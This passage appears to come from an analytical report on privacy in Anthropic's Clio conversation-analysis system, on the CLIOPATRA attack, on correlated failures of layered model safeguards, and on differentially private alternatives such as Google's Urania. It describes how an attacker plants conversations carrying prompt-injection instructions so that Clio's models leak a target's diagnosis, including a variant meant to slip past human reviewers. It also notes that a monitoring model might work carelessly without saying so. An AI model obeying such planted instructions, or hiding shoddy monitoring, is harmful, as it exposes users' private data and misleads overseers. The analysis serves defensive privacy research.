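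The attacker planted conversations resembling what the target might have written, so that Clio would group them with the target's. The researchers set the minimum cluster size at 50 and planted 49 conversations, so the planted group could appear in the output only if at least one other conversation joined it. The planted text also contained instructions, a form of prompt injection, meant to make Clio's models include the disease in the cluster's description.

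The attacker then looked for the disease in the published descriptions, either with a simple text search or by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 read them all. If the search found nothing, the attacker guessed. For comparison, the researchers had the same model guess each disease from the known facts without Clio's output, and it was right 22% of the time.

| Models running Clio | Planted group joined by the target | Right answer, text search | Right answer, Claude reading |
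|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 89% | 71% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 | 46% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 39% |

The attack was least successful against Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts, but it still did clearly better than guessing.

These success rates include both diseases the attacker found and diseases the attacker guessed. To separate the two, the researchers ran a version of the text search in which the attacker answered only after finding a disease in a matching description.

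| Models running Clio | Cases in which the attacker answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The paper's conclusion that the attack can extract sensitive information from "up to 65%" of medical chats refers to the Qwen result in this table. That figure is the share of cases in which the attacker gave an answer, and all but one of those answers were right. The corresponding figure for Claude is 17%.

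Of the text search's 34 correct answers with Claude, 17 came from Clio's output and 17 were lucky guesses. The attacker would have got about 4 of the first 17 right by guessing alone, so the attack revealed roughly 13 diseases that they would otherwise have got wrong.

The lower figure is also the more worrying one. An attacker who is right 34% of the time but cannot tell when has little more than a guess, and by the ICO's reasoning a guess is not a disclosure. An attacker who answers 17 times and is right every time knows whose diagnosis they have found. The perfect score does rest on few cases, and the true precision p could be somewhat lower. The value at which 17 correct answers in a row would be a one-in-twenty surprise is

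p¹⁷ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.84

Taken together, the 56 correct answers with Gemma, Llama and Claude push that limit up to about 95%.

The text search's advantage over guessing depends on how accurate the guesses are. When the researchers gave the model an example of each disease, its guessing score rose from 22% to 36%. The text search also improved, reaching 44% with Claude, because it uses the same guesses when it finds nothing. Its advantage fell from 12 percentage points to 8. Better guessing doesn't change the answers found in Clio's output, which were already correct.

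Attacks succeed more often when the attacker already knows more about the user. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the success rate approached 100% with Clio running on Qwen, though guessing alone was already right about half the time.

### Which safeguards failed

Instructed extraction failed to remove the disease from about half of the targets' summaries when Claude wrote them. It also passed the planted instructions to the next model when it should have paraphrased them.

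The attack exploited clustering that was working as designed. Clio is meant to group similar conversations, so anyone who can guess roughly what a person wrote can write something similar, which may end up in the same cluster.

The minimum group size then gave no protection, because Clio counted the attacker's conversations as though they came from 49 other people. The privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines points out in *Research highlight* that researchers have known for decades that attackers can defeat k-anonymity by adding records of their own. Clio shows the cluster of planted conversations if the target's conversation joins it, and hides it if no other conversation does. This clearly fails the EDPB's inference test, because the output reveals the disease only when the target's own conversation is in the data.

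Finally, the model that described the cluster followed instructions in the summaries it was supposed to describe, and the model auditor approved every description it received that leaked the user's information.

The figures for Claude suggest where the attack usually broke down. The disease survived extraction in 49% of cases, and the target joined the planted group in 43%. If these were independent, both would happen in about

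0.49 × 0.43 ≈ 0.21

or 21% of cases, not far above the 17% in which the attacker found the disease. Most targets were therefore safe because extraction removed the disease or clustering put them elsewhere. Those who got past both steps had little protection left.

The experiment with API keys supports the same conclusion. The attacker, who knew the type of app and the company's name, recovered all 56 keys that extraction had left in the summaries.

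### Fewer successes in larger samples

The attack becomes much harder when Clio analyses more conversations, because the target is more likely to end up in another cluster. The researchers measured this with five known symptoms, again letting the attacker abstain. With Claude models, the attacker gave an answer in 26% of cases when Clio analysed 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000, and all of these answers were right.

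The last figure is two targets out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The 2026 studies were larger still, at about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers also kept the average cluster at 50 conversations whatever the sample size, and Anthropic's clusters are probably bigger. The Stanford team received 891 clusters across several questions, so if each question covered the whole sample, its clusters averaged at least 280 conversations. The model that describes clusters reads only 50 summaries from each, so in a cluster of 280 it would have about an 18% chance of reading any particular person's summary.

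*CLIOPATRA* treats even 2% as a serious breach because it holds that a private system has to protect everyone, including people with unusual conversations. The EDPB's draft supports this view, since under it an attack that reliably exposes one person is enough. The experiment also shows that small runs are unsafe. A company that used a Clio-like system on 1,000 or 10,000 conversations, perhaps from a single hospital's chatbot, could not rely on the number of conversations to hide each user.

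### Would planting work against the real Clio?

Anthropic accepts that an attacker could plant conversations but considers the difficulty "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would not know the study's question in advance, or when to plant the conversations, because Anthropic publishes the sampling period only afterwards. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled, form a cluster large enough to appear, and pass automated and human review.

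Random sampling is the strongest of these obstacles. Suppose, for illustration, that a study takes one conversation in a thousand. An attacker who wanted 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to enter about 49,000. A determined group could do this, since the campaign to copy Claude's abilities made nearly three million exchanges a day. But no amount of planting makes it more likely that the target's conversation is in the sample. If the target had one relevant conversation and the attack then worked 2% of the time, the overall chance of success would be

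0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002

or one in 50,000. The odds improve if the target returned to the subject many times, or if Anthropic narrowed the study to a rare topic and took nearly every match.

*CLIOPATRA* suggests that attackers can deal with sampling by planting extra conversations and answering only when the attack has clearly worked. They can then stay confident in their answers, but they succeed less often. If 1,000 planted conversations end up in a cluster with the target's, the describing model has a 5% chance of reading the target's summary. At 100,000 chats, planting 1,000 conversations brought the target into the cluster in 9% of cases with Claude. The combined success rate is therefore below 0.5%, even for targets already in the sample. Anthropic's planned increase in minimum cluster size would also help, because attackers would have to plant more conversations, making the model less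 likely to read the target's summary.

Secrecy about timing and questions is a weaker defence, because an attacker could keep planting for months and what users asked Claude to do is an obvious question for almost any study. Automated review is weaker still, given the auditor's record. Anthropic's staff might well notice a cluster that described one patient, so the researchers also built a version of the attack intended to get past human reviewers. With Claude, this version found an answer in 25% of cases, compared with 26% for the original, and only about 15% of its descriptions still mentioned the person's age, gender or symptoms. However, the researchers report no test with human reviewers.

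They reply to Anthropic that giving outsiders access gives attackers both motive and knowledge, and that audits should assume a stronger adversary than the Imperial team. The argument about knowledge is persuasive. An outside researcher who writes a study's question does not have to guess it, may know roughly when the study will run, and receives the results. Anthropic's threat model includes a malicious researcher and someone who plants conversations, but only as separate threats. A researcher who did both would face fewer obstacles, and the trial run on WildChat would not expose them, because the planted conversations would be only in Claude's traffic.

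Anthropic probably understates the reward when it describes the result of a successful attack as moving "a handful of abstracted cluster labels", because the attacker in the experiment learned a diagnosis. Some attackers would also find it worthwhile just to show that the attack works, a motive the ICO recognises in its list of intruders. Still, most people who want to know a former partner's diagnosis have easier ways of finding out than entering tens of thousands of conversations for a small chance of success.

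In discussing the attack, Desfontaines said Clio might be safe enough in practice, because Anthropic took a random sample and, as far as he knew, did not share the data publicly. He objected that Anthropic relied on neither fact in its privacy analysis and presented Clio's design as protective in itself. Anthropic has since published clusters from three studies, so privacy now depends more on the sampling, but the company has not published its sampling rates.

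Neither study settles how much risk planting poses to real users. The Imperial team worked with real clusters but could not alter them. In *CLIOPATRA*, the attacker could plant any text, but only in a copy of Clio and against invented targets whose messages all contained a diagnosis. The paper tests attacks on one person at a time and leaves open whether planting for many targets at once would still work. It also assumes that the attacker could test the planted text in advance on the same models that Clio used.

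Anthropic could close much of this gap by letting outside testers plant conversations during a live sampling period. The targets would be volunteers, so no other user's information would be at risk, and the test would include random sampling, Clio's current models and the staff who read every cluster. Because random sampling would rarely select a volunteer's conversation, Anthropic could add the volunteers' conversations to the sample deliberately, then multiply the measured success rate by the chance that an ordinary user's conversation would have been selected.

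## Whether imperfect layers add up, and what a mathematical guarantee costs

None of Clio's safeguards is reliable alone, so the case for the system rests on using them in sequence. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Each layer stops some of the failures that reach it.
- The layers fail independently, so a detail that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.
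- The chance that a detail gets past every layer is therefore the product of the layers' failure rates.

Clio's layers do stop failures. Instructed extraction, for example, cut the share of texts containing private information from about 10% to 1.5%. It is much more doubtful that the layers fail independently, and most of the protection expected from combining them depends on that.

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information was left at the end of the process, rather than multiplying the layers' failure rates, which would have assumed that the layers fail independently. But a Claude model made the measurement, so it may miss the same kinds of private information as the layers do.

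### How much depends on independence

Suppose, for illustration, that 1.5% of summaries are unsafe and that two later checks miss 1% and 2% of unsafe text. If the checks fail independently, the share of summaries that are unsafe and get past both is

0.015 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.000003

or three in a million. Now suppose that one unsafe summary in ten contains something that neither check can recognise, such as a revealing combination of ordinary facts. If the checks treat the other nine as before, the share becomes

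0.015 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0015

or about 1,500 in a million, 500 times as many. A third check with the same weakness would barely reduce this number, however well it did on everything else.

In this example, each check misses more than a tenth of unsafe summaries. A company could still have honestly measured miss rates of 1% and 2% if its test contained only leaks that the checks can recognise, such as inserted names. If those were the true rates for real leaks, at most 150 summaries in a million would get through, however correlated the checks were, because the two checks cannot both miss more than the better one misses alone. That is 50 times the original estimate, but a tenth of the 1,500.

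A later layer's usefulness depends on how often it catches the leaks that earlier layers missed. Clio's auditor was 98% accurate on inserted details, but in *CLIOPATRA* it approved all 163 descriptions in which a diagnosis had already got past two other models.

Anthropic could measure this directly by running several hundred synthetic conversations containing private details through the whole pipeline and recording which details survive each stage. It could then compare the number of details that reach the end with the number expected from multiplying the stages' individual failure rates.

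### Why models miss the same things

One shared cause of failure is that the models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, substantially more so when they come from the same developer or share an architecture. Claude models fill three of the four model roles in Clio.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that identifying information might persist through several stages of Clio, "especially if failures are correlated across stages". Their remedies are regular audits and moving Clio to the latest Claude models. Newer models should miss fewer details at each stage. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more, so better models may make it less justified to multiply the stages' failure rates together, even as they make the system safer.

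Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A privacy pipeline does not take a vote, because one layer is enough to remove a summary. The more relevant figure is therefore how often every model failed, which was on 1.6% of questions. This is much better than any single model managed, but much worse than independence would predict. Fifteen independent models would all fail on 1.6% of questions only if each were wrong about 76% of the time:

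0.76¹⁵ ≈ 0.016

Models that bad could hardly have reached 84.3% by voting.

Giving many models a veto also means that more safe clusters are wrongly rejected. If each of 15 auditors wrongly rejected 2% of safe clusters, and these errors were independent, Clio would lose about 26% of its safe clusters (1 − 0.98¹⁵).

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of model judge on grading tasks. The two kinds made correlated errors, even with each vendor's more capable models. The study could not separate the possible causes, which include similar training and a shared tendency to read instructions too literally. These results make it unsafe to assume that a second model's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, although none of the percentages applies directly to Clio, because they come from legal questions and grading rather than privacy checks.

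Agreement between models does not prove that their answers are right. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), accuracy estimates that assume independent errors become unreliable when models share errors, and consistent shared errors produce no contradictions to detect. The study shows that a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can sometimes reveal shared errors that the answers do not. A company that has two auditors approve every description would see only their answers, so it could miss these errors.

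The instructions can also cause shared failures. Clio's extraction prompt and its auditor's examples both focus on names, so even unrelated models following them could miss the same combinations of ordinary facts. This is probably the easiest cause to fix, since Anthropic could rewrite one prompt so that the model looks for something different.

A single text can also affect several stages. A planted conversation may contain an instruction that the extraction model copies into its summary and the next model then follows, so one layer's failure causes the next. Attackers also choose text that gets past every layer, so failure rates measured on ordinary conversations are a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed.

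A monitoring model might also do careless work without saying so, and layers that use the same model could then fail together.

### Layers that differ in kind

Some of Clio's safeguards do not depend on a model's judgement of a text. Software that counts accounts cannot mistake a surname for an ordinary word, and a rule that only six people may open a file protects names and revealing combinations of details equally well. These safeguards have their own weaknesses, but there is little reason to expect them to let an accidental leak through just because a model overlooked it.

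Human review is only partly independent of the auditor. Reviewers have information the auditor lacks, but they tend to miss the same combinations of ordinary facts.

Random sampling is the clearest example of a layer that differs in kind. In the hypothetical above, about 1,500 unsafe summaries out of a million got past both checks. If Anthropic had sampled one conversation in a hundred, about 15 would have got through. This reduction is the same whether the models fail separately or together, because the text of a conversation does not affect its chance of selection.

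Different kinds of safeguard can fail together against an attacker. The attacker can plant enough conversations in a cluster to meet the aggregation threshold, and the same conversations can carry instructions for the models. *CLIOPATRA* concludes that layering weak heuristic defences "does not compound into strong privacy".

This conclusion is too strong as a general statement about protection in practice. With Claude models and 100,000 chats, the attacker confidently recovered 2 of 100 diagnoses, whereas anyone who could read the original messages would have learned all 100, so the layers clearly gave some protection. The conclusion is right about guarantees, though, because the result for one attack puts no limit on what a better attack could achieve.

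### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy sets such a limit. It is a property of the procedure that produces an output, and it holds no matter how someone attacks that output. The procedure must be partly random, so the same data can produce different outputs.

Let M be the procedure, and let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs E,

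Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Suppose that x includes Priya's request for an email, x′ leaves it out, and E is the set of all outputs that mention a dentist with lupus. The definition limits how much her conversation can raise the chance of such an output. It resembles the European Data Protection Board's suggestion of running an anonymisation process with and without one person's records, but it sets a numerical limit on the difference, which must hold for every possible dataset.

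ε (epsilon) is often called the privacy budget, and smaller values give more protection. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. If a description of a dentist with lupus had a 1% chance of appearing without Priya's conversation, including her conversation could raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, ignoring δ. With ε = 25, the factor is about 72 billion. An output that was almost impossible without her conversation could be certain with it, so the guarantee alone gives her almost no protection.

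The number δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions to the limit. It should be very small, such as one in 100,000.

Counting shows how a procedure can meet the definition. Suppose that 40 conversations in a cluster mention lupus. Before publishing the count, software adds a random whole number n, chosen with probability proportional to

e^(−ε|n|)

The noise n is most likely to be near zero, and it can be negative. Removing Priya's conversation lowers the true count by one, which changes the probability of any particular published count by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, the noise is between −2 and 2 about 93% of the time, so a count of 40 is still useful, but a count of one is hard to tell from zero, as intended.

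This protection holds even if a model doesn't follow its instructions, because ordinary software adds the noise after the models have finished. If a planted instruction makes a model record lupus in a conversation about cooking, the count changes by one, and the noise already allows for that. The guarantee also holds when an attacker wrote every conversation except Priya's, so it isn't weakened by fake accounts, which can defeat a minimum group size.

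The mathematical guarantee holds only if the code is correct. It covers only what the procedure releases, so staff with access to the stored conversations could still read them.

### How Urania works

Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio's rich descriptions make formal guarantees hard to apply. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the descriptions. The system, built at Google, works in five steps.

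1. A model summarises each conversation in one sentence, and software turns the sentence into an embedding. The prompt has no instruction to protect privacy. It even asks the model to list names and organisations, which is safe because the system never releases the answers.
2. A private version of k-means chooses the cluster centres, with noise to hide the effect of any one conversation. Software then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but does not publish the assignments.
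3. Software counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and drops any cluster whose noisy size is too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks at most five relevant keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts how often each keyword occurs, adds noise and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A model writes a name and a two-sentence description for the cluster from those keywords alone.

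The last model may describe a cluster badly, but it has no private text to reveal. Its description is as private as the noisy keywords, because further processing cannot recover information they do not contain.

Without the limit of five keywords per conversation, one conversation could change every count on the list, and no fixed amount of noise would hide its effect. Even with the limit, a conversation can change five counts, so the software must add about five times as much noise to each count as it would for a single count. If this step has a privacy budget of 1, each count will typically be off by about seven.

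Chance alone would also give some keywords high counts. Among 200 keywords that nobody used, the highest count would typically be in the low twenties. A keyword must therefore occur in dozens of conversations to stand out reliably. This hides Priya's lupus, but it also hides any other subject that only ten people raised.

The keyword list needs protection too, because an unusual word on it could come from a single conversation. In one version, a model suggests keywords for every conversation, and software keeps only those with a high enough noisy count. In another, Liu and colleagues took the list from WildChat, the public collection of chats. This uses none of the privacy budget, but the list may miss topics that appear only in the private data.

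### How the budgets add up

Each step that uses the conversations reveals a little more about them, so the budgets add:

ε = ε(clusters) + ε(sizes) + ε(keyword counts)

The keyword counts use the same amount of privacy budget however many clusters there are, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster. This formula takes the keyword list as given. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues also used a budget of 1 to build the list, so the totals below include that 1.

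They tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of about a million chats, and compared its output with that of a simplified, non-private version of Clio. The last column shows how many of the non-private version's topics Urania also found.

| Name of setting | Clusters + keyword counts + sizes + list | Total ε | Factor e^ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 + 5 + 1 + 1 | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
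| Low privacy | 8 + 4 + 1 + 1 | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 | 150 | 8% |

Without noise, the keyword method found 91% of the topics. Writing descriptions from keywords therefore loses some detail, but adding noise loses far more. The "high privacy" setting loses more than 90% of the topics, yet it still allows one conversation to make an output 150 times as likely.

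### What disappears

Private clustering causes much of the loss. As the privacy budget shrinks, the algorithm finds fewer useful cluster centres and puts some of them where there are no conversations. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest.

Between the two weakest settings, the number of clusters fell by 11%, but the share of topics found fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the algorithm systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, although they could not tell which from their tests. Uncommon topics are the most likely to be lost, because a small group of conversations affects the position of a cluster's centre less than a large group does.

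The remaining descriptions can also be much vaguer. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private system put this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. Urania's label would not help someone studying how Russian speakers use the assistant.

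Despite this, a model that compared the two systems' summaries chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that Urania's summaries are good. The rate hardly changed between the weakest and strongest settings, even though the strongest lost most of the topics, so the model's choices probably depended on something other than detail. When the model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

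Another test measured how close each private description was in meaning to the nearest non-private one. The strongest privacy setting scored best, which is less surprising given that 300 broad descriptions can each resemble something in the non-private set while most of the topics in that set have no match.

### Testing the privacy of Urania

Liu and colleagues also tried to detect whether a sensitive conversation was in the data. They made 99 ordinary synthetic conversations and one about a medical subject. They ran each system 200 times and included the medical conversation in half of the runs. A simple detector then looked for summaries that resembled the medical conversation.

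The detector's score was how often it would rank a run with the medical conversation above a run without it, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private system. With 100 runs of each type, chance could easily move either score by 0.04, so the difference is weak evidence that Urania protects better. The test used a privacy budget of ε = 21, which allows the conversation to change the probability of an output by a factor of more than a billion, so the formal guarantee was very weak.

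The attack in *CLIOPATRA* is a harder test because the attacker plants conversations to draw out one patient's diagnosis. The researchers built a simplified, worst-case version of Urania. Its keyword list included every disease in the experiment, it had no minimum cluster size, and it published the top keywords without using a model to turn them into a description. The table shows how often the attacker was right when they gave an answer.

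| Models | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

With Clio, the attacker could trust a diagnosis that appeared in a matching cluster, but Urania's noise could put a random disease in a cluster where nobody had mentioned one. The attacker then couldn't tell a real diagnosis from a false one.

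At ε = 25, the 48% result for the attacker using Claude models may be no better than guessing. An attacker who already knew five of a patient's symptoms could guess the disease about half the time without seeing any output, and the attacker in this test may have known that much. The table does not show how many patients the attacker gave an answer for, so we cannot work out how many diagnoses each system exposed.

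These results are better than the formal guarantee, which at ε = 25 would allow a far more damaging attack. Noise can confuse one attacker even when the privacy budget is too large to guarantee protection against others. The researchers chose large budgets mainly for comparison with Clio and say these would probably be inadequate in real use.

A small privacy budget (ε) would give protection that does not depend on the attack. Suppose noise alone would produce the patient's actual disease one time in 47, because the experiment used 47 diseases. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, including the patient's conversation could raise that chance to at most about 6%, however many conversations the attacker planted.

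The test also made Urania's task unusually hard. A list of 200 general keywords would probably leave out most of the 47 diseases, and Urania cannot name a disease that isn't on its list. That would also make it less useful for studying health questions.

### Larger samples and smaller budgets

A company with enough data can have both a small privacy budget and detailed results. The noise for a given budget stays the same size however many conversations there are, so an error of 35 would ruin a count of 50 but hardly affect a count of 2,500.

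Google used Urania on real conversations in 2026. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They report a total privacy budget of at most 0.04 with δ = 0, so one conversation could change the probability of any output by at most about 4%. The study still produced roughly 800 clusters, some quite specific, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores".

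Part of this protection comes from random sampling. If each conversation has a probability q of being selected, and the analysis of the selected conversations has a budget of ε, the budget for the whole process falls to

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

An analysis with ε = 1.6 on one conversation in a hundred would have an overall privacy budget of about 0.04, because unselected conversations cannot affect the output. This lower budget holds only if outsiders do not know which conversations the company selected.

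Tucker-Ray and colleagues do not give their sampling rate or show how they divided the budget, so outsiders cannot check the figure of 0.04. By definition, the guarantee means only that one person's conversation hardly changes the chance of any given output. This is slightly weaker than their claim that the guarantee makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data, because a secret that appeared in thousands of conversations could still be published.

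Nobody checked the classifications against the original conversations, so the researchers treat their results as showing general directions, not precise amounts. Differential privacy allows such a check, because authorised staff could read 200 conversations and publish an error rate with noise added. But Google had decided that nobody would look at individual prompts or images for this study.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues list two newer differentially private methods for the same task, CALLIOPE and SHIP. CALLIOPE works without embeddings, so it may avoid the private clustering that caused Urania to lose so many topics.

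### Keeping the data from the company as well

Urania protects people's privacy from anyone who reads the results, but the company still holds the conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that also limits the company's access. Google uses it to study the topics of transcripts in Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech.

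A user's device encrypts the data before uploading it and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. The data can be decrypted only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and can prove which program it is running. A separate key service, which runs in the same kind of environment, gives the decryption key only to programs on the list. Google publishes the code, and a public log lets outsiders check which versions Google uses.

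Inside the protected environment, a small Gemma model assigns each transcript to a topic. It processes one upload at a time, and the software resets it after each one so that nothing carries over. Only totals with added noise leave the environment. Even if an analyst wrote a prompt to single out one user's transcript, the noise would hide the answer.

The hardware keeps Google's staff from reading transcripts, and the noise keeps readers of the totals from learning about any one transcript. Even with both protections, someone might learn something from the length of the encrypted data or the time a program takes, and users must trust that the chip manufacturer is not working with Google.

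Cheu and colleagues also plan to offer minimum group sizes, but only for customers willing to trust the system's operator. An untrustworthy operator could get around a minimum by inventing uploads to make a group look large enough, but could not get around noise this way.

The Recorder system has an easier task than Clio because its topics are fixed. It publishes how many transcripts fall under each topic, while Clio publishes sentences about what people wanted. A company that needs only totals can therefore get a formal guarantee while losing much less detail.

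### One conversation is not one person

Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, but many people have hundreds. If someone has k conversations in the data, their combined effect can be as large as

e^(kε)

With ε = 1 and 20 conversations, this factor is about 485 million. A person who mentioned the same illness in all 20 would have almost no formal protection, even though each conversation on its own would have a good deal of it.

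Because the budget in the Gemini study is small, someone with 50 conversations about images would have a combined budget of at most 2, which allows a factor of about 7.4. This guarantee is weaker than the 4% limit for one conversation but still meaningful.

A company could protect each user directly by using only one of their conversations, or by limiting how much each user can change the counts. It would then have less data or need more noise, and would have to know which conversations belong to the same person. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

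Descriptions of such systems do not always make clear whether the guarantee covers a user or a single upload. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* calls the Recorder guarantee "user-level", whereas Cheu and colleagues say that it covers one upload from one device. The two are equivalent if each user uploads only once in the period studied, but very different if a device uploads every day for a month.

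Differential privacy also cannot replace the safeguards in a safety run, because it is designed to hide whether any one conversation was in the data, and a safety run has to find individual offenders. With ε = 1, someone with one dangerous conversation could be at most about 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as if they had never used the service, so the system would be useless for catching them.
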